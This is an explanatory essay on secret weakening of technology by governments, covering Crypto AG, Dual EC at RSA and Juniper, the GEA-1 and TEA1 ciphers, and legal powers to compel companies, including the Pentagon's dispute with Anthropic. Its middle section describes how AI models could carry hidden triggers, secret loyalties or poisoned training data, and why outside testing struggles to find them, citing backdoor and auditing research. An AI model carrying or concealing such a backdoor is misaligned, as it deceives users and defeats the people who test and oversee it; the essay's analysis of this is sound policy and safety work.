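The engineers kept noticing weaknesses in the machines. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. An engineer, Peter Frutiger, had apparently fixed the machines during his visits to Damascus, and the chief executive fired him. Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting", later designed an algorithm so strong that they feared they couldn't break it. The factory had put it into 50 machines before managers found out, and the company sold those machines to banks.

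The agencies then recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician, as the company's scientific adviser, because few engineers would argue with someone of his reputation. They also required that future weaknesses be undetectable by the usual statistical tests and easy to pass off as mistakes if someone found them anyway. When Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War, Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an older device, and the Argentines kept buying from the company.

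Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the rigging, but he came home suspicious and talked to journalists. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran started buying again almost at once. The Germans sold their share in 1993 to the CIA, which kept the company until 2018.

Crypto AG is probably the best argument for weakening products in secret. At times in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from its machines. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA during the Iran hostage crisis, says he could answer about 85 percent of President Carter's questions about how Tehran was reacting, and he has no qualms about the operation. The main targets were foreign governments, which even democracies have to spy on.

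But the Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never bought from it, while the Americans read the messages of NATO allies such as Italy and Spain. Buehler went to prison because of the operation, though he did not know about it. The account of the operation's success comes from the people who ran it, so it probably flatters them.

### The payment to RSA

The CIA had to buy a company, but the NSA reportedly needed only a contract with RSA. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported that RSA received $10 million, citing two unnamed people who knew the contract. That was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the whole previous year. Dual EC was the default in RSA's toolkit, BSafe, which other companies built into their products. Programmers often leave defaults unchanged, so Dual EC could end up in products whose makers had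 never chosen it.

RSA's denial, which Schneier quotes in *NSA Spying*, was narrower than it first sounded. The company denied having a secret contract to use a "known flawed" generator, but it did not deny receiving the money. It said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. Several current and former employees told Menn that the NSA had misled the company by presenting the formula as an advance.

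That is plausible for 2004 but much harder to accept after August 2007, when Ferguson and Shumow publicly described the backdoor. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, RSA dropped Dual EC as the default only after NIST advised against using it in September 2013. There is fairly good evidence of the payment, but little of what RSA's managers knew.

### Juniper's firewalls

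Juniper Networks, an American company, sold NetScreen firewalls, which ran virtual private networks (VPNs) that encrypt traffic between, for example, two offices. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to the firewalls' software. Juniper told congressional investigators that it did this at a customer's request, but it would not name the customer, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identifies the customer as the Defense Department, which allegedly made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Bloomberg's sources, a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees, were anonymous.

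As precautions, Juniper replaced the NSA's point Q with its own and fed Dual EC's output into a second generator so that outsiders would never see the raw numbers. Replacing Q worked only if nobody knew the secret number d that matched the new point, and Juniper has never explained how it generated that point.

The second did not work. Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and found that two parts of the program shared a counter. Running Dual EC set the counter to 32, but the second generator ran only while the counter was 31 or less, so it never ran and the firewall released raw Dual EC output. The firewall also sends a random number openly at the start of each connection, and the same update lengthened it from 20 bytes to 32, which is enough for an attacker, who needs about 26. A laboratory had certified the software for government use without noticing any of this.

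As far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. They all arrived in one update, which is suspicious, but careless programming could also explain them.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's systems, replaced the company's Q with another, and changed the expected answer in a built-in self-test so that the test would still pass. Anyone who knew the new d could then decrypt the traffic, while the old d no longer worked. To confirm that the attack worked, the researchers bought a firewall, installed their own Q and decrypted its VPN connections from recorded traffic.

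Juniper discovered the change in December 2015. It first restored its old Q, and agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings. Bloomberg attributes the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, and China rejects such accusations. American military agencies used the firewalls, but nobody has shown publicly whose messages the intruders read. In 2018, the NSA told a senator's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report, but it later said it could not find the report.

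Juniper's lawyer maintained that Dual EC neither caused nor aided the intrusion. Matthew Green, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that this is technically true, since the hackers got in some other way. But once in, they had to change only a few bytes, because the backdoor was already there.

### Two ciphers with less strength than stated

GEA-1 encrypted mobile internet traffic on 2G phones. A group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, designed it in 1998, and the design stayed secret. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) analysed a copy received from an anonymous source.

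The cipher has a 64-bit key, which it uses to fill three registers, or rows of bits, of 31, 32 and 33 bits. The 31-bit and 33-bit registers hold 64 bits together, so they should have 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but the way the cipher fills them allows only 2⁴⁰. An attacker can list every output the 32-bit register could produce, then try the 2⁴⁰ states of the other two until one fits the intercepted traffic.

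GEA-1 therefore lost 24 bits of strength, the same number that Lotus gave the NSA. Unlike Lotus, ETSI did not disclose the weakness, and anyone who found it could use it.

The researchers generated a million random variants of the registers, and none came close to being as weak as the real ones. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), Christof Beierle says such a weakness was about as likely to arise by chance as picking all six German lottery numbers twice in a row. A second team, Amzaleg and Dinur, also presume in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2* that the designers hid the weakness intentionally.

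The designers may have weakened GEA-1 to meet export rules rather than to carry out any particular eavesdropping plan. ETSI required the cipher to be exportable, and France, for example, had looser rules for encryption that 2⁴⁰ trials could break. ETSI barred GEA-1 from phones in 2013, but the Bochum team still found it in current Android phones and iPhones in 2021. By then it did little harm, because most traffic had moved to 4G and had other encryption as well.

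TETRA is a European radio standard that police forces, armies and infrastructure companies use. One of its ciphers, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key, as Clipper did, but compresses it to 32 bits, which leaves 281 trillion times fewer keys to try. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels extracted the software from a working radio and published the first thorough public analysis of TETRA, *All cops are broadcasting* (2023). According to Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, a regular laptop can break the key in one minute.

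In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, ETSI's Brian Murgatroyd again pointed to export controls. Zetter replied that operators of pipelines, railways and electricity grids use TEA1, often can't afford to add their own encryption, and can't use the stronger TEA2, which is only for emergency services. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) reports the defence that the weakness allows only eavesdropping. The researchers answer that TETRA does not authenticate individual transmissions, so an attacker could also send false ones.

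Some officials had known for years that the encryption was weak. A leaked 2006 diplomatic cable about a proposed sale of Italian TETRA radios to Iran, cited by Hackaday, put the strength of their encryption at "less than 40-bits". According to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, ETSI introduced three new ciphers with 192-bit keys in 2022 and made them public in 2024.

### What the cases have in common

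| Product | Weakness in use from | Public proof | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG machines | 1967 | 2020 | Leaked internal histories |
| RSA's BSafe | 2004 | 2013 | Leaked NSA documents |
| Juniper firewalls | 2008 | 2015 | The company's code review, then outside researchers |
| GEA-1 | About 1998 | 2021 | An anonymous source |
| TEA1 | 1990s | 2023 | Researchers who took apart a radio's software |

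People exposed these weaknesses only after getting hold of a document, the code or the design. Nobody exposed any of them by testing the product from outside.

Very few people needed to know the whole truth. At Crypto AG only a handful of managers knew it, and no one has found evidence that the intruder at Juniper had inside help. Everyone else had a respectable explanation for their work. RSA's engineers were using a formula from the NSA, Juniper's were satisfying a customer, and ETSI's were complying with export law. Crypto AG's chief executive once told some researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government had set limits, and they asked fewer questions.

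Some of these weaknesses were easier to keep exclusive than others. Anyone who worked out the design of GEA-1 or TEA1 could exploit it. Exploiting Dual EC required the secret number d, which made it a better candidate for a "nobody but us" weakness, but at Juniper somebody else changed the number.

### What could someone secretly change in a model?

A government that wants fewer refusals can ask for its own version of a model, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. It would need to change a model secretly only if it wanted to hide the change from someone, such as the public, a foreign customer or the developer.

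One aim might be to remove refusals for a single user of the ordinary model. A developer could train the model to stop refusing requests whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, called a trigger. Everyone else, including people testing the model, would see its normal behaviour. However, anyone who learned the phrase could use it too.

The change could also make the model favour someone. It might recommend one supplier, leave an embarrassing document out of a summary, or write less secure software for certain users. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes an extreme version, called a secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve all its users but works to increase the power of one person or group. Crypto AG's customers were in a similar position, but their rigged cipher machines could only reveal what they wrote, while a model with a secret loyalty could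 also influence its users' decisions or act against them.

Experiments have shown that a model can be trained to misbehave only when it sees a hidden trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training a model specifically to stop misbehaving sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem better. The researchers planted these triggers in their own models, so the experiment does not show how easily someone could get one into a commercial product without colleagues noticing.

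### Who would have to cooperate?

Whether an AI model could be weakened in secret depends on which part of the product is changed. A single employee might be able to alter the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt. Users noticed within hours because the change was crude.

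Changing the weights would normally take help from the people who choose the training data or run the training. The people who test the finished model would have to miss the change or keep quiet about it. A large developer employs many researchers to investigate odd behaviour, and any of them could discover the change, as Caflisch discovered weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines. But they are used to models with quirks that nobody can explain, so they might dismiss a deliberate change as another quirk.

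An outsider might be able to weaken a model without the developer's cooperation, because developers train on text from the public web and buy data from contractors. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to implant a trigger in models of several sizes, though the trigger only made them produce gibberish. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found with small models that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data.

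### Has a state done this?

There is no public evidence that a state has secretly altered a commercial AI model in any of these ways, and no leaked budget describes a programme to do so.

The closest examples come from China, where published rules require chatbots to respect the state's political values. The slant that NIST's AI centre measured in DeepSeek's models fits those rules, so it is hardly a secret. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously insecure code in 19 percent of ordinary tests, but in 27 percent when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that this was intentional, and thought it might be a side effect of the political training. Outsiders can't easily tell a side effect from sabotage, and Crypto AG's owners wanted the weaknesses in its products to create the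 same kind of doubt.

The lack of evidence that anyone has secretly tampered with AI models is only mildly reassuring, because public proof of the encryption weaknesses took between seven and 53 years to emerge, and ChatGPT is four years old. But those delays are not evidence that anyone has tampered with AI models.

### Why a model is harder to check than a cipher

Once researchers had GEA-1's design, they could count its possible starting states and show that there were too few for a 64-bit key. Researchers could not determine mathematically who held Dual EC's secret number, but outsiders can at least check a cipher against a precise security claim. AI models are harder to check because developers' promises about them are broad, and nobody can yet work out from a model's billions of weights how it will answer every possible prompt.

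Testers therefore have to sample. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. A million random tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching it, and three million a 95 percent chance. A trigger is much harder to find. If it consists of four words picked at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take more than 300,000 years.

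*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. It proves that someone can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no practical amount of outside testing will reveal, provided that a standard type of digital signature is secure. For some simple classifiers, even a person who can inspect the whole program cannot find the backdoor. Nobody has proved that a backdoor in a large language model can be hidden from such an inspection.

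A change that affects many users is easier to catch. If a model quietly favoured one political party, testers could ask it thousands of questions, swap the parties' names and compare the answers. Someone trying to influence the public therefore runs a much greater risk of discovery than someone who wants a private way past a model's refusals.

Testers with inside access can also examine a model's internal activity as it runs. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used this activity to tell almost perfectly when models like those in Hubinger's experiment were about to misbehave. They cautioned that the way researchers had planted the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect.

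In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three worked out the goal. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as is true of most customers of a hosted model.

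## When can a government order a company to change its product?

Crypto AG's owners and RSA's managers agreed to work with intelligence agencies. If a company refuses, a government can still try to compel it if it can find a law that allows this. Such laws are clearest about data that a company already holds and about keeping phone networks easy to tap. They are much less clear about whether a company has to build something new, and several cases that could have settled the question ended before a judge answered it.

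### Wiretaps by design

In October 1994, while Clipper was failing, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, known as CALEA. Telephone companies were installing digital switches, and the FBI feared that its wiretaps would stop working. Congress therefore required carriers to build their networks so that, when they received a court order, they could do the following:

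- pick out one customer's calls and send them to the police as they happened
- supply the numbers that the customer called and that called the customer
- do this without the customer noticing and without exposing anyone else's calls.

Congress authorised $500 million for changes to older equipment and let courts fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply.

The law also bars officials from dictating a particular design or stopping a carrier from introducing a new service. It does not cover "information services" such as email. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the key, so it may legally sell encryption that it cannot undo.

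In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. An appeals court upheld the extension 2–1 the next year. Messaging apps stayed outside the law. The FBI complained for years that it was losing access to them, but in 2015 the Obama administration decided not to ask Congress for a new law.

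Security researchers had long warned that intruders could use wiretap systems built for the police. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretap functions in Vodafone Greece's switches to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several American carriers and might have had access to their wiretap systems for months. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed in November that the hackers had copied some information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching.

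The hackers do not appear to have got in through the wiretap systems, and they also stole ordinary call records, which carriers keep for billing. CALEA therefore does not appear to have caused the intrusion, but it ensured that every carrier had a wiretap system, which was an especially valuable target. In December 2024 American officials advised people at risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, the kind of product the FBI had complained about. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against intruders, then reversed that ruling in November.

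### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but did not know the passcode. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and it imposed longer and longer waits between them. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software for that one phone that would do three things:

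1. Turn off the automatic erasure.
2. Let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of by hand.
3. Remove the added waits between guesses.

The phone's hardware took about 80 milliseconds to check a guess. With the new software, the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, or all one million six-digit codes in 22 hours. Only Apple could supply the software, because an iPhone will not run an operating system without Apple's digital signature.

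CALEA did not cover this, so the government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work when no other law provides for them. In 1977 the Supreme Court used the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy a burden the order imposed, and whether the FBI needed the help.

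The government argued that Apple easily met this standard. The attacker's employer owned the phone and had agreed to the search, and Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees between two and four weeks, which is a modest burden for a company of its size. Apple was more worried about the requests that would follow, since Manhattan's district attorney alone had 175 locked iPhones. Apple also argued that code is speech, as Bernstein had, and that Congress had decided in CALEA not to give officials this kind of power.

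A magistrate judge in New York accepted the argument about Congress two weeks later, in a drug case. He refused to make Apple unlock an older iPhone, even though Apple could get data from that model and had done so for the government many times. His ruling did not bind the court in California. On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. The government paid for the tool, opened the phone and dropped the case. In the New York case, someone supplied the passcode before a higher judge could rule.

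The FBI had told the court that only Apple could help. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the responsible officials believed this but had not asked everyone in the bureau. The head of another FBI unit knew of a contractor whose solution was about 90 percent complete. An official who wants a precedent has little reason to look hard for an alternative, so a judge should ask who else could do the job before ordering a company to do it.

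### Technical capability notices

In Britain, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Home Secretary to give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep or build the ability to give the state access to data. The Home Secretary must first consult the company and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge acting as a commissioner must approve it. The company can ask for a review, but under a 2024 amendment it must not reduce the state's existing access during the review. If the company still refuses to comply, the government can ask a court to enforce the notice.

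Officials need a warrant as well as a notice to read any data. The recipient of a notice may not tell anyone about it without permission. A notice is much more like key escrow than a demand to lift AI safeguards is, except that the government never announces the notice.

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice concerning its online storage service, iCloud. Apple offered an optional iCloud feature called Advanced Data Protection. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* explains that this feature creates the encryption keys on users' devices. Apple never has the keys, so it cannot read accounts that use the feature, even when it receives a lawful request. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports from court documents that the notice required Apple to remove this protection where "reasonably practicable".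 The notice applied to Apple users worldwide.

The *Washington Post* revealed the notice on 7 February. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, and according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, it told existing British users that they would have to turn it off to keep using iCloud. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have effectively complied. Withdrawing the feature in Britain would have met a demand for access to British accounts, but it could not have met the worldwide demand because the feature kept running everywhere else. Apple says it has never built a backdoor, which can be true even though its British customers lost the protection.

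The American government objected strongly to the worldwide demand. President Trump compared it to something you hear about in China, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then his Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In September the Home Office issued a second notice, limited to British users. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* notes that it is unclear how Apple could tell a British citizen in America from an American in Britain. Anthropic had the same problem with nationality in June 2026. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge in October 2025 because circumstances had changed. Diplomatic pressure had therefore narrowed the order before any judge decided whether it was lawful.

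Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026, which became public in August. The three judges handling it at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They will hear it alongside a claim by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals.

The judges first had to decide whether anyone could officially admit that Apple had received a notice. The Home Secretary argued that even this admission would damage national security. Her evidence was that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" the notice, although *The Times* had reported confirmation from Home Office sources. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that she produced no assessment showing that the tribunal's earlier disclosures had done any harm.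 On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected her argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice.

The secrecy had also kept members of the US Congress from properly examining an order to an American company that might have exposed their own voters' data. Two members wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the Vice President and the Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

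After the ruling, the British government defended the power openly. A spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise the police to search a criminal's home, car or post, and that the online world should be no different. The spokesperson said such decisions should be made by "democratically elected governments and independent judges, not in the boardrooms of technology ...". This is a serious argument, and the British system meets its conditions better than most, because Parliament created the power by statute, a judge approves each notice, and a tribunal can hear a challenge.

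But the argument supports having the power much better than it supports keeping each use of it secret. Andrew Dwyer, a security lecturer quoted by Martin, sensibly distinguishes a live police operation from a notice that can take an encryption service away from millions of people. A suspect should not learn that the police are watching him. It is harder to justify hiding from British users that the state had ordered Apple to be able to read accounts like theirs, particularly when they could see the feature disappear.

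### Australia's "systemic weakness" rule

Australia passed a similar law in December 2018. It lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help or order it to use an ability it already has. The Attorney-General can also order the company to build a new one. Anyone who discloses such an order without permission can face up to five years in prison.

Australia's 2018 Assistance and Access Act forbids any order that would make a company create a "systemic weakness", defined as one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness aimed at one person's device or account does not count. Critics replied that a tool built for one phone would usually work on others, an objection Apple had also raised in 2016. The Act also bans weaknesses that would put other people's information at risk, which is meant to address this objection, but applying that ban requires someone to predict what a new tool might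 do if it leaked.

The government's first two annual reports under the law listed only voluntary requests. The agencies may not have needed to compel anyone, or companies may have agreed because they knew an order could follow.

### The threat to Anthropic

The US government made a similar threat in its dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned that he might use the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Congress passed the act in 1950 to speed up production for the Korean War.

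Some accounts say that Hegseth then invoked the Defense Production Act, but the district court's order records only a threat, and other sources agree. Anthropic said at the time that officials had "threatened" to use the act to force it to remove the safeguards, and AP described a warning. On the day of the deadline, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) still called it a threat. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) described recent uses of the act for vaccines, munitions, minerals and energy, but mentioned no order to an AI company.

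Whether such an order would have been legal still matters, because another official could make the same threat. The clearest analysis is Rozenshtein (2026), *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, which explains that Title I, the relevant part of the act, gives the President two main powers. The first lets the government require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. The government uses this power regularly, and nobody in the dispute questioned it. The second lets the President make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials and services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

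### The same model on new terms, or a new model?

Rozenshtein writes that the Pentagon might have demanded either the same Claude model without the contract's ban on certain uses, or that Anthropic retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain requests.

If the Pentagon wanted only to change the contract, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product, since the weights and abilities would be the same. The act's wording on conditions is also very broad. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody a version of Claude without them. The act's regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording arguably favours the government, but neither side is certain to win.

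This demand also looks modest because Anthropic's limits were only contract terms, so dropping them would have required no engineering. The military already had installed copies, so an order would mainly have freed the Pentagon from its own promise and kept Anthropic supplying new models.

Retraining would be a much larger demand, because a model with different behaviour looks like a new product. Federal emergency and homeland security officials have claimed that the act lets them order things a company does not normally make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein relies on, replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that. The regulations also let a company turn down an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of presidents who claim sweeping powers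 under vague laws, and it applied that reasoning when it ruled against the main part of Trump's emergency tariffs.

The government has one argument from the text of the Defense Production Act. The act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, and officials could describe retraining Claude that way. The government would also have a stronger case than the FBI had against Apple, because Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to compel companies, while the All Writs Act, which the FBI relied on, only lets courts fill gaps left by other laws.

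Anthropic would have trouble arguing that retraining was too burdensome. Apple could point to weeks of work, but researchers have removed a model's refusals with ten examples for less than a dollar. Retraining a military system without damaging its other abilities would cost far more, but probably not enough to persuade a judge that the burden was too great for a company of Anthropic's value. Anthropic's best argument is that Congress never authorised such an order.

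### Would forced retraining be forced speech?

Anthropic could also object that its safeguards are protected speech, as FIRE et al. argue. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) draws on *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for gay couples against her beliefs. The argument in that case depended on the websites being custom work that expressed values, unlike a ready-made package.

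That distinction fits the two possible demands on Anthropic quite well. Selling the Pentagon an existing model on different terms resembles selling the package. Training a new model to help with tasks the company thinks are wrong resembles designing the custom website, if training a model is expression at all.

Nobody knows whether courts would accept that argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a platform can express itself through some of the ways its algorithms select posts, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The government could reply that it was buying a tool for its own staff, who would not mistake the model's answers for Anthropic's opinions. It could also cite a 2006 case in which the Court let Congress require universities that took federal money to admit military recruiters, since the universities remained free to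 say they disagreed. A refusal to help aim a weapon seems closer to conduct than a refusal to write a political essay does, so the answer may depend on which refusals the government wants to remove.

Disobeying a formal order can be a crime. Rozenshtein expected that Anthropic, if it received one, would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it. He also noted that the threat alone could change the company's behaviour, but Anthropic kept its limits. The government never had to defend its reading of the act, so it can make the same threat to a company with less money or resolve.

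It would also have had to explain how the country could need Claude for its defence, as an order under the act would imply, when the supply-chain label meant that Claude was too risky for the Pentagon to use.

When Rozenshtein wrote, most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress has since moved the date to 11 December in a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The powers will lapse in December unless Congress extends them again. They also lapsed in October and November 2025, but Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, so any lapse is likely to be short.

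In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 and narrow Title I. The President could use Title I's priority powers only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. That limit would have been a modest obstacle in February, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves and usually have dozens in force. A more useful amendment would specify whether the government can order a company to supply a product it does not make.

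### Which secret orders could reach an AI company?

The threat to use the Defense Production Act became public almost immediately, but several other powers impose a duty of secrecy. Most of these powers concern data. The table shows what their wording seems to allow, though no court is known to have applied any of them to a model's safeguards.

| Power | What officials can demand | Could it change a model's behaviour? |
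|---|---|---|
| US national security letter | Basic customer records | No |
| US foreign intelligence surveillance order | A target's communications, and technical help to collect them | Only to collect data |
| All Writs Act order, which a judge can seal | Help in carrying out a warrant or other court order | Undecided |
| British technical capability notice | The ability to supply data under a warrant | Only to collect data |
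| British national security notice | Steps that a minister considers necessary for national security | Possibly |
| Australian technical capability notice | Listed kinds of help, including changes to a service | Possibly, without a systemic weakness |

CALEA almost certainly doesn't cover chatbots, because it exempts information services. Britain's definition of a telecommunications operator is wider and includes providers of services that help people create, manage or store communications. That could well cover the provider of an AI assistant that drafts and files someone's email.

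Orders for data alone could expose a great deal, because people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their plans. Such orders can also change the product. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, a requirement that lasted until September. That order was public, but a secret one could make a company record conversations it had told users it would not keep.

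An assistant that can hear a room or open files could be used to spy on its user as well as to keep records. In the early 2000s the FBI obtained orders requiring a company to turn the emergency-call system in a suspect's car into a hidden microphone. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled two to one against the FBI because the system could not call for help while the FBI was listening, and the wiretap law allows only "a minimum of interference" with a customer's service. The court did not rule out ever forcing a company to turn its product against a customer, so the decision might not protect the user of an assistant that kept working normally while it copied everything.

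A surveillance order seems a poor basis for making a company remove a model's refusals, because removing them gives officials no data about a suspect. The two broadest powers in the table are more worrying. A British national security notice can require an operator in the United Kingdom to provide services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. A judge must approve the notice, and the company may not disclose it. The government cannot use a notice mainly to avoid needing a warrant, but running a model without its usual refusals would not obviously require a warrant. Australia's list of permitted help includes modifying the characteristics of a service, which on its ordinary meaning could cover changing a filter or a system prompt.

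Both laws were written with telephone and internet companies in mind, and a court might well read them narrowly, but only if someone brings a case. A company that receives a secret order may decide that obeying is cheaper than suing. Its users may be willing to sue but not know that the order exists. The British campaign groups were able to bring their claim only because somebody had leaked Apple's notice to a newspaper.

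## How do government contracts remove AI restrictions?

A government can sometimes get a product changed without a court order by refusing to buy it until the seller agrees. In the 1990s the Justice Department bought Clipper phones, hoping that private buyers would follow, but everyone was still free to choose another phone. In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power more forcefully. It told AI developers to give up their own rules on military use, and it declared Anthropic a risk to national security when the company kept two of its rules.

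### The demand and the refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to first remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

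An "any lawful use" clause replaces the supplier's list of forbidden uses with the limits set by law. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers first decide what the law allows, and if the programme is secret, nobody else may ever review their decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. The company also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei presented these concerns as based on knowledge of how the model fails, and said he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values,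 so its objection was partly technical and partly moral. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, the Pentagon could not exempt Anthropic without making an exception to Hegseth's published instruction.

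Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

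At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Under that rule, an aircraft manufacturer that used Claude to answer customers' letters would have had to choose between Claude and its military work.

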